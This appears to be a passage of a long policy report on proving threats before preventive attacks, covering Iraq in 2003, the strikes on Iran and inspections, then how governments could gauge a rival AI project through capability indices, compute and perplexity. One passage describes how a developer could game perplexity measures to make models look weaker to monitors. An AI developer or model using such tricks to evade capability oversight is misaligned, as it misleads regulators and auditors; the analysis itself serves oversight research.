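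By November inspectors had still not visited any of the bombed sites. Their only inspection in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025 but had never let inspectors see it. The IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

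Iran blames the attackers for the lack of monitoring. It told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also argued, in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. Saddam's officials similarly feared that lists of their old weapons sites might be used to choose targets.

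The threat of attack makes Iran's refusal of inspections much less informative. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Iran has diverted uranium for a weapon, and that if it has, it would refuse inspections 95 percent of the time. If an Iran with nothing to hide would refuse only 20 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of diversion to 54 percent. But if fear of bombing would make an innocent Iran refuse 80 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 23 percent.

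Iran's refusal is still harmful. The four Western governments insist that its legal obligations apply even in wartime and that no technical or safety problem now keeps inspectors out. The IAEA has suggested gradual steps, and Iran could take some of them without revealing much that would help an attacker. Iran also hid nuclear work from inspectors long before anyone bombed the country. But an attacker that demands inspections while threatening more strikes should expect a refusal and not treat it as strong evidence of a bomb.

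The strikes may also have changed what Iran wants. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested in September that Iran's reasons for building a weapon might be getting stronger as the war went on. If so, Iran has become more likely to decide to build one at a time when outsiders are less able to detect that decision.

In the numerical version of the model, poorer detection alone leads to more mistaken attacks. If D can detect only 20 percent of secret programmes instead of 50 percent, it has to strike blindly 75 percent of the time to deter T, and attacks on states that are not arming rise from 120 to 171 in 300 cases. By mid-November 2026 the talks had stalled and speculation about new American strikes was growing. On November 29 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections under threat while the IAEA refused to condemn the earlier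 attacks, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet PressTV.

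## Who must prove what, and to whom

Iran wants the threats to stop before it admits inspectors, and the governments threatening it want inspections first, so it matters a great deal which side must prove its case. In November 2002 the UN Security Council put the burden of proof on Iraq, requiring Saddam Hussein's government to show that it had disarmed.

### Iraq's duty to account for its weapons

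The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations, offered it "a final opportunity to comply" and demanded a full and accurate declaration of its weapons programmes within 30 days. A false or incomplete declaration, combined with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further breach.

Iraq's obligations dated from the end of the Gulf War. The Justice Department's *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002) recounts that Resolution 687 required Iraq to let inspectors supervise the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq accepted those terms in April 1991, but that summer it destroyed many of the weapons without inspectors present.

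In December 2002 Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages, many of them recycled from earlier declarations. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that they did not resolve the old questions. Iraq said it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence of the destruction. An Iraqi air force document also suggested that some 6,500 chemical bombs were missing from its accounts. Blix warned in February 2003 that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but American officials had been drawing that conclusion for months.

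There is a good case for making a state like Iraq bear the burden of proof. Iraq knew what weapons it had made and where it had put them, and the inspectors did not. It had accepted the burden in exchange for a ceasefire and then lied for years. If missing records always counted in a suspect's favour, any government could hide its weapons, destroy the records and wait for the inspectors to give up.

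The usual objection is that nobody can prove a negative. Inspectors may search a thousand buildings when the weapons are in the next one. Brookings' *Uncertainty and WMD* asks whether 100 people inside Iran, each saying that it has no nuclear weapons programme, should change American opinion "one iota", and implies that they should not. That goes too far. If people would be less likely to deny a programme when one existed, their denials are at least some evidence that there isn't one, though no number of them would amount to proof.

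The objection is weaker when the suspect has to account for a known quantity. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and announced this in 1993. It then opened its records and sites to the IAEA, which satisfied itself that the bombs were gone. Blix cited South Africa to the Council as an example of what Iraq should have done.

Even a state that really has disarmed may be unable to produce convincing records of it. The Iraq Survey Group eventually learned that Iraqi scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened to say so. Suppose a disarmed Iraq would have lacked convincing records 70 percent of the time, and an armed Iraq 95 percent of the time. If the initial probability that Iraq had weapons was 60 percent, the missing records would raise it only to 67 percent. The Council could reasonably count the gaps against Iraq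 when deciding whether to lift sanctions, but they were weak evidence that the anthrax still existed.

Resolution 1441 also left open what would happen if Iraq failed to comply. It warned of "serious consequences", but the American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that it contained no "hidden triggers" for war. Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed, but a government that wanted to invade still had to justify the invasion. Similarly, a taxpayer who has lost his receipts may have to pay more tax, but a prosecutor must still prove fraud to send him to prison for it. The Bush administration treated the gaps in Iraq's account of its weapons as most of the case for war.

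### Powell at the Security Council

The administration accepted that it had to make its case in public. *Deliberating Preventive War* (Payne 2005) collects the standards that officials set for themselves. The 2002 National Security Strategy promised that "the reasons for our actions will be clear". Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, set a much stricter standard than the one percent doctrine when she said that the threat must be "very grave", that the United States must exhaust other means, and that the risks of waiting must "far outweigh" those of acting.

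On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to meet those standards before the Security Council. He showed satellite photographs and drawings of mobile laboratories, and played recordings of Iraqi officers. He told the Council that these were "not assertions" but facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence. His own department's analysts had marked 38 claims in a draft as weak or unsubstantiated, and his team had removed or changed 28 of them. He also left out the claim about African uranium, which President Bush had made in his State of the Union address eight days earlier.

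The remaining claims were still mostly wrong, including those about mobile laboratories, aluminium tubes and a chemical stockpile. Powell's claim that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in chemical and biological weapons came from a prisoner, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who later took it back. The claim about the range of Iraq's missiles was the most accurate, and the inspectors confirmed it themselves.

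The recordings were real, but they were weaker evidence than they sounded. In one, an officer told another to check for "forbidden ammo" before an inspection. Powell quoted an order to "clean out" the scrap and abandoned areas, but the State Department's own translation had "inspect." A government hiding weapons might give that order, but so might one that had none and feared that an old shell would turn up.

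Because Powell made the case in public, others could check some of it. Nine days later, Blix told the Council that the movement of munitions in one pair of Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. The IAEA rejected the theory about the tubes within about a month. The claims that outsiders could not test, such as those from Curveball and al-Libi, lasted until after the invasion.

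The United States and Britain failed to win a second resolution backing war. Payne notes that France, Germany and Russia were content to let the inspections continue. According to MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), no other member of the Council had made regime change its official policy, so even members who believed Powell might not have wanted the war he was proposing.

### What the law asks an attacker to prove

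Under the UN Charter, a state that uses force without the Security Council's approval must report to the Council that it was defending itself against an armed attack. In *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, D'Alessandra (2026) writes that the burden of justifying the attack "unequivocally falls on the state using force".

In 2003, American lawyers looked for a case that was easier to prove. According to *U.S. Security Strategies* (2004), the formal justification for the invasion relied mainly on Resolution 678, which had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, and on the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. The Justice Department argued in its opinion that the original authorisation had never lapsed, so the United States had to show only that Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms, which it plainly had. The United States did not have to show that Iraq was about to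 attack anyone, or even that Iraq still had the weapons.

The theory's weakness is that the Council, which had made the demands, was still considering what to do about them. If any member could decide for itself that a breach had revived a twelve-year-old authorisation, the United States would hardly have needed to seek a second resolution.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) directly addressed the burden of proof later that year, in a case about oil platforms. The US Navy had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker, and a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. The United States said it had acted in self-defence. At the hearings, which began two weeks after Powell's presentation, its lawyers showed satellite pictures of Iranian missile sites.

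The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible, and that it had not done so. The judges called the evidence about the mine, which included serial numbers matching Iranian stocks, "highly suggestive" but not conclusive. Iran did not have to prove its innocence. It won no damages, however, because the court found that the American attacks had not violated the trade provisions of the treaty under which Iran had sued. The *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (International Court of Justice, 2003) sets out both sides' arguments.

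The judges did not say how strong the evidence had to be, and one of them, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised the court for this. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds an implicit standard emerging from this case and an earlier one between Nicaragua and the United States, but concludes that a 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in Congo made the standard unclear again.

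In *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense*, published before the invasion, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell (2002) argued that a state may use force before an attack reaches it if it has "clear and convincing" evidence that the attack is under way, or that an enemy who has already attacked is preparing to do so again. Her example is the Japanese fleet sailing towards Pearl Harbor, which the United States could lawfully have struck first if it had had such evidence that the fleet was under orders to attack. She thinks the United States and Britain met this standard in Afghanistan in 2001, because they could tie al-Qaeda to a series of attacks and had evidence that more were coming.

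Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim substantially more likely to be true than not, according to Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* (2019). This standard is less demanding than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The United States, Britain and Australia have adopted a vaguer formula, which requires a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. According to the same article, this is probably weaker even than the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. Daniel Bethlehem, the lawyer who devised the formula, wrote in a footnote that the conclusion needs "a high degree of confidence", so he may have meant something stricter than the governments that quote him do.

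A high standard of proof helps little if a state has to prove only part of its case. Under O'Connell's rule, the attacker must prove an attack, and possessing a weapon does not count as an attack. Without that requirement, a state could prove each of the five beliefs a preventive attack depends on to an 80 percent standard and still have only a one-in-three chance of being right about all of them.

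Matthew Waxman, another law professor, thinks O'Connell's approach is too rigid for secret weapons programmes. Waxman (2009) argues in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons* that in the hardest future crises, the intelligence will be open to reasonable dispute and nobody will be able to settle it with high certainty. He would allow a narrow exception to the need for Security Council approval when force is reasonably necessary. The attacking state would have to meet an objective standard, so its leaders' sincere belief in the threat would not be enough. Waxman also points out that rules of evidence involve policy choices. For instance, if refusing inspections counts heavily against a suspect, states have more reason to admit inspectors, but an innocent state that refuses is more likely to be attacked.

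These tests would have applied differently to Iraq in 2003. The United States would have failed the ICJ's test at once, because it had no Iraqi attack to prove. O'Connell rejected the invasion plan seven months beforehand, even assuming that Iraq was developing the weapons. A breach of disarmament rules is not an armed attack either, so in her view only the Council could have authorised force. She would have reached the same conclusion if the search teams had later found everything Powell described.

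Evidence matters much more under Waxman's test. In October 2002 a reasonable government could have believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but the dissents made the nuclear claim harder to accept. By March 2003 the inspectors had access and were finding nothing to support that claim, and Blix had told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years. It was then hard to call an invasion necessary. But a test that depends so much on judgment is also easier to misuse, because the officials who were certain about the tubes would also have been certain that they were being reasonable.

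### Legal judgments on the attacks on Iran

When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it told the Security Council that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, distinguishes two relevant definitions of an imminent attack. The stricter one requires the enemy's preparations to be advanced and observable. The looser one requires the enemy to have the capability and an irrevocable intention to attack at some point, and defenders who rely on it usually add that this is the last chance to prevent the attack.

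Israel could not meet the stricter test, since Iran had no nuclear weapon to launch. Under the looser test, it had to show what Iran's leaders had decided. Al Jazeera's *Are Israel's attacks against Iran legal?* quotes the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who saw "little evidence" that Iran had irrevocably committed itself to a nuclear attack and wrote that Israel had to provide such evidence. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) also places the burden on Israel, and later on the United States. The American agencies' published judgment that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme made the burden especially hard to meet, because a state that has not decided to build a bomb can hardly have made an irrevocable decision to use it.

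An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* applied Bethlehem's formula and found Israel's campaign a justified response to an imminent attack, partly because nuclear missiles would do enormous harm. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, also called the attack lawful, but the institute published the opposite view in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). As with Israel's arguments in 2007, the size of the harm can lower the threshold for force but is not evidence of Iran's intent.

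The legal scholars Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie argued that Israel did not need to show imminence because it was already at war with Iran, and the strikes were only a further stage of the fighting. O'Connell replied in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Defending international law in the attacks on Iran* that there was no intense fighting between the two countries when Israel struck. O'Connell added that Iran's help to Hamas and the Houthis did not make it a party to their wars, just as American help to Ukraine does not make the United States a party to that war. As in the American case in 2003, the lawyers defending the strikes replaced a difficult question about what would happen with an easier one about what already had.

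The United States relied on the same argument in 2026. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) called the new campaign "only the latest round" of a continuing conflict, which the United States had joined at Israel's request. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026) pointed out that the document appeared on April 21, almost two months into the war. D'Alessandra thinks the claim is factually wrong because the United States and Iran were not fighting each other before February 28.

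She also finds that nobody had put forward evidence of an imminent Iranian attack. Over 100 international law experts reached the same conclusion in an open letter, which Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn* (2026) reproduces. D'Alessandra quotes the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who had treated the imminence of the nuclear threat as important in judging the 2025 bombing campaign. They thought the second campaign was harder to justify because, by all accounts, the first had set Iran's nuclear programme back.

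The argument that Iran would have hit American bases after an Israeli attack was no more successful. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich, whom D'Alessandra also quotes, argues that a state with influence over the first attacker must use it to prevent the attack. A state that helps plan the attack cannot claim to be pre-empting the response to it.

*Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the campaign, but Just Security described a broad consensus forming among international lawyers that it went beyond self-defence. That consensus concerns what the attackers had to prove and had not proved. It doesn't establish that Iran was harmless, and a lawyer could share it and still think Iran would have built a bomb.

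### The moral arguments

The Times of Israel's *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar* (2026) reports that some people concluded the 2026 attacks were illegal but right. Philosophers had been debating whether preventive war could be right since the Bush administration announced its doctrine.

In a 2004 article, the legal philosopher David Luban asked which rule about preventive war would be best if every state could use it. He argued that a general licence would make war far too common. Any country that grew stronger would give its rivals grounds to attack, and knowing this would give it grounds to attack them first. The danger was real. Joyner (2009), in *Jus ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation*, recalls that in 2003, when India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons, India's foreign minister said India had "a much better case" for pre-emptive action against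 Pakistan than the United States had in Iraq.

A general licence would make it easier for governments to claim that they followed the rules. Even governments that break the rules spend a lot of effort on such claims, which weakens the reply that governments start wars when it suits them, whatever philosophers permit. Other states would have little reason to accept a second reply, that only a few responsible states should have the right, and most states consider themselves responsible.

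Luban does allow an exception for what he calls rogue states. Such a state has a militaristic government, a record of violence, an ideology that favours violence and a growing capability to act on that ideology. He counts an attack by such a state as imminent because it is very probable, even if it is not close in time. These criteria are sensible, and outsiders can observe much of what they cover. But Saddam's Iraq had a long record of violence, and the American agencies said that its capability was growing. A government that trusted them could have thought it was applying Luban's exception correctly. The agencies were wrong about Iraq's capability, which was the condition that would have ruled out the war.

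The philosopher Randall Dipert thinks that writers on just war have paid too little attention to what an attacker must know. In his view, the evidence must justify a leader's belief, however sincere that belief is. He also points out that states face uncertainty outside preventive war too. A state that has just been attacked may be wrong about who did it or whether more attacks will follow, as the *Sea Isle City* case illustrates.

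Dipert is right that the attacker's uncertainty is not enough reason to reject preventive war. But the same standard of knowledge is much harder to meet before a war than during one. In Treverton's terms, who fired a missile is a puzzle, while what a government will choose several years from now may be a mystery.

Another objection applies even when the attacker has excellent evidence. A preventive war kills soldiers who have attacked nobody, and civilians who live near them, because of what their rulers may do later. We don't normally think it permissible to kill people for a crime that someone else has yet to commit.

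Defenders of preventive war compare the target to a conspiracy. Police can arrest people who plan a murder before anyone is hurt, and people don't generally think this punishes the innocent. The comparison works fairly well for rulers who have decided to attack and officials knowingly preparing the attack, but badly for conscripts and laboratory cleaners. It also requires an actual plan, and Iran's leaders in 2025 had apparently not made the decision that would have made them conspirators. An air strike also punishes its targets without the trial that arrested suspects receive.

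Defenders of preventive force also point out that the people the rival would kill are innocent too, which is why the objection does not rule out every preventive attack. But the attacker is certain to kill some people and may not save any others. Many people also think killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. If each death the attacker causes counts as five times as bad as one it fails to prevent, and deaths are the only cost of force, the threshold probability rises fivefold, from 10 to 50 percent in the original example. Anyone who weighs deaths this way needs far better evidence than the expected-cost rule alone would require.

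### Review before and after an attack

Whatever the standard, somebody has to decide whether the attacker has met it. In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General saw no need for new rules. The panel, quoted by Joyner, wrote that if there were good arguments for preventive action, "with good evidence to support them", states should take them to the Security Council. Joyner considers this too complacent. The Council had not managed to authorise such attacks, and any of its five permanent members can veto one for reasons unrelated to the evidence. He would instead treat the rules on force as persuasive political norms, not binding law. That would leave an attacker with even less to prove, though it might describe how powerful states behave.

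The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a more ambitious system in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). A state wanting to attack would first present its evidence to the Security Council. After the attack, an impartial commission would enter the target country, compare its findings with the state's claims, and judge whether the force had been proportionate. If the claims were false, the attacker would face penalties, such as paying compensation. If they were true, the states that had opposed the attack might have to bear more of its cost. If the Council deadlocked, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies, under similar rules.

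Penalties for false claims could make a government's claims about a threat more believable. Suppose a state expects to gain 20 units from an attack but will lose 50 if its claims turn out to be false. A government that privately puts the chance of the threat at 80 percent expects to lose 10 units to the penalty, so it attacks. A government that puts the chance at 30 percent expects to lose 35, so it does not. Other states could infer from a government's willingness to risk the penalty that it thinks the threat is likely.

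The scheme works only if the commission can find out the truth. If it could expose only half of all false claims, the doubtful government's expected penalty would fall to 17.5, and the government would attack. A commission could have worked in occupied Iraq, but it could have done much less in Syria after 2007 or in Iran since 2025. So governments that prefer air strikes to invasions would face the weakest review.

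The fine would also be very hard to collect. The United States would not have let a commission bill it for Iraq, and it could have vetoed any attempt by the Security Council to make it pay. Buchanan and Keohane hoped that states would accept the rules in advance, before they knew which side of the next dispute they would be on, but powerful states already have a good idea.

A government that makes false claims may still lose credibility, an informal penalty that restrains leaders who think they need to persuade someone. Payne predicted that the distortions over Iraq would make it harder for the United States to win support for later attacks, even against a serious threat. This happened to some extent in 2007, when Bush refused to attack Syria, partly because of Iraq. The loss of credibility did not stop Trump in 2026.

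The scheme would also have to deal with honest mistakes. Even if estimates are well calibrated, one in five governments that attack on an 80 percent estimate will be wrong. Fining those governments would make all governments more careful, but it would punish some that acted reasonably. A commission could follow Waxman and ask whether the evidence justified the claim at the time, but it would need access to that evidence.

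### The disclosure dilemma

Governments often refuse to show their best evidence, sometimes for good reason. If a government releases a recording of two officers, they learn that someone is listening to their radio. If it releases a photograph from inside a reactor, a security service may be able to work out whom to arrest. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma, in a 2019 article of that name. A state may know that another is breaking the rules and want to expose it, but keep quiet to protect the source.

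Israel faced this problem with its photographs of the Syrian reactor and would not let the United States publish them. Powell, by contrast, gave up some secrets to play his recordings to the Security Council, but he still could not let its members question the informant Curveball.

Secrecy also protects governments whose evidence is weak. Suppose a government's evidence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that it would withhold strong evidence 60 percent of the time, to protect its sources, and weak evidence 95 percent of the time. If it says it cannot show its evidence, the chance that the evidence is strong falls only from 50 to 39 percent, so outsiders learn little from the refusal.

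Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that can study secret intelligence without spreading it. Their main case is the IAEA, which began to accept intelligence from member states after it missed Iraq's programme. They found that as the agency became better at protecting secrets, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. An attacker that won't show its evidence even to such a body probably doesn't have much. In the example, if a government with strong evidence would withhold it from the body only 10 percent of the time, a refusal would lower the chance that its evidence was strong to about 10 percent.

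Experts can expose bad evidence quickly when they get to see it. The United States gave the IAEA the documents about uranium from Niger in February 2003, and by March 7 the agency had told the Security Council that they were not authentic. Blix's inspectors also visited many sites that intelligence agencies had suggested. He later said that they had found something in only three cases, that none of it was weapons of mass destruction, and that this had shaken him. If the American agencies had treated these visits as a test of their sources, they would have become less confident before the invasion.

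Confidential review has drawbacks, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge. A state with good intelligence can choose which violations to reveal and keep quiet about its friends', which gives it influence over the inspectors. Everyone else has to take the inspectors' word for what they saw. Intelligence agencies can also use inspections to collect secrets. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Iran can cite that precedent when it says that inspectors' findings could help the United States choose targets.

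## Judging how close a rival AI project is to dangerous capability

Inspectors who get back to Iran's enriched uranium will be able to weigh it, and they know roughly how much a bomb needs. A government worried about a rival's AI project has nothing so definite to look for. The rival might be building a model that can break into power grids, help someone design a virus, or do AI research so well that its owner pulls far ahead of everyone else.

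To judge how close the rival is, an outside observer has to estimate:

1. how capable its best model is, including models it has not released;
2. how fast its models are improving;
3. how much of its research AI already does, since that could make the next models arrive sooner;
4. what the developer plans to do with the models it has and the ones it is about to train.

In December 2026, the chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published rare figures on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the figures covered three unreleased models. The best scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index of general capability, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2.

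Fable 5 had scored 169.9 in June, so Anthropic's scores had risen by about 16 points in five months, and the unreleased model was roughly two months ahead of the public one. That gap is fairly small, but Anthropic releases models often. If a developer stopped releasing models, outsiders would have to extrapolate from an older and older one.

### No significant quantity for AI

The IAEA can count Iran's uranium in "significant quantities" of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 because the amount needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes. But the computing needed for an AI model of a given ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell that fast, 25 kilograms would shrink to about 4 kilograms after one year and less than 1 kilogram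 after two.

There is also no agreed scale for AI capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the scale we would need to a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Test scores have no such fixed unit. Anthropic uses its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of results, so it can compare models that took different tests. This is a sensible way to rank models, but it doesn't identify a score at which a model becomes dangerous.

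Some dangers are easier to test for. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 percent, according to a translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). But answering questions about viruses is a long way from making one, and a high score does not show how much the model would help an attacker make one.

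Anthropic has tried to define a danger point for AI that does AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" when AI is a plausible cause and capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic told investors in autumn 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

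METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated from inside Anthropic. It concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic's own threshold is in the middle of that range. METR's investigators wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. Anthropic also made the investigators remove most of what they had found most informative. If people with that much access cannot tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to do better.

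### Chips, data centres and power

A government can learn a lot about a rival's computing power. Chip makers report their sales, large data centres take a long time to build, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment and power lines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch called its estimates for individual developers more tentative than its usual work.

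Spending is another indicator. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. These figures leave little doubt that the company was growing very fast, but they don't show what it was using the chips for. Developers need chips to serve their customers as well as to train models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how they also run many experiments before committing to a long training run.

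A major training run can take up a surprisingly small share of all this. Consider a run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a size that American laws use to identify the most advanced models. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in training. The run therefore needs

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. That is 0.15 percent of the world's total. The chips and their cooling would draw something like 40 megawatts, a small part of the largest new sites. A satellite could easily find the building without revealing whether anyone inside was training a dangerous model or running a chatbot.

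AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how this could produce a false alarm. The United States could see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead in AI, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. As with Iraq's aluminium tubes, the purchase is weak evidence of a surge if the rival would have made it anyway.

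Counting only the chips inside a country can also lead analysts to miss a dangerous project, because developers can rent chips abroad. Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to overseas chips entirely. A slower schedule would also give outsiders fewer new models to examine.

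### Training compute

Knowing how many operations went into training each model would tell an observer more than counting chips. Outsiders have tried to estimate this number, and their estimates for Anthropic have usually been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed this the same day as Kaplan, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had made a similar mistake before. In March, Willison (2025) posted a correction from a writer who had learned from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

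*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶.

Anthropic's public models were as good as their test results showed, and it had built them with fewer operations than outsiders had estimated. The lower figures therefore do not mean that Anthropic was less advanced than outsiders thought. An analyst who had stolen the true figures and assumed that Anthropic was no more efficient than anyone else would have rated its models too low.

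The size of this error depends on how far ahead or behind the rival's methods are. Suppose analysts know that a rival used exactly 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If efficiency improves sixfold per year, that is equivalent to about 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations using the analysts' own methods if the rival's methods are a year behind theirs, and 30 × 10²⁵ if they are a year ahead. The higher figure is 36 times the lower one, even though the analysts know the rival's compute exactly.

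Laws that rely on training compute have the same problem. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, in about 15 months developers will be able to do with 10²⁵ operations what now takes 10²⁶. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments need so much of it.

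### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity. It measures how uncertain a language model remains about the next word after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

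Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and published OpenAI's figures to start the discussion. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't level off as quickly as ordinary test scores. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant.

Kaplan replied that this later stage is a serious gap in the measure. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 give the figures for four OpenAI models:

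| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Of the four models, o3 was the best and GPT-4o was far behind it, but a spy who obtained only the losses would have thought that GPT-4.5 was the best and the other three were almost equal. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a lower limit on what a model can do.

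The error can last for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone watching that number alone would have thought OpenAI had stalled while it was inventing reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved over time, at about half the rate of the best downloadable models (range 35 to 75 percent).

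A developer that wanted to look weaker could also manipulate the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones that only competent auditors with access to the training data and code could catch.

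Finally, each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so an observer cannot compare OpenAI's figures directly with Anthropic's. This is probably the easiest problem to fix. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could build a shared test set without much trouble.

### Published models and China's lag

Outsiders learn most when a developer releases a model. Many Chinese companies release "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. The US government tests them through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists assessing the capabilities of adversaries' AI systems among the center's tasks.

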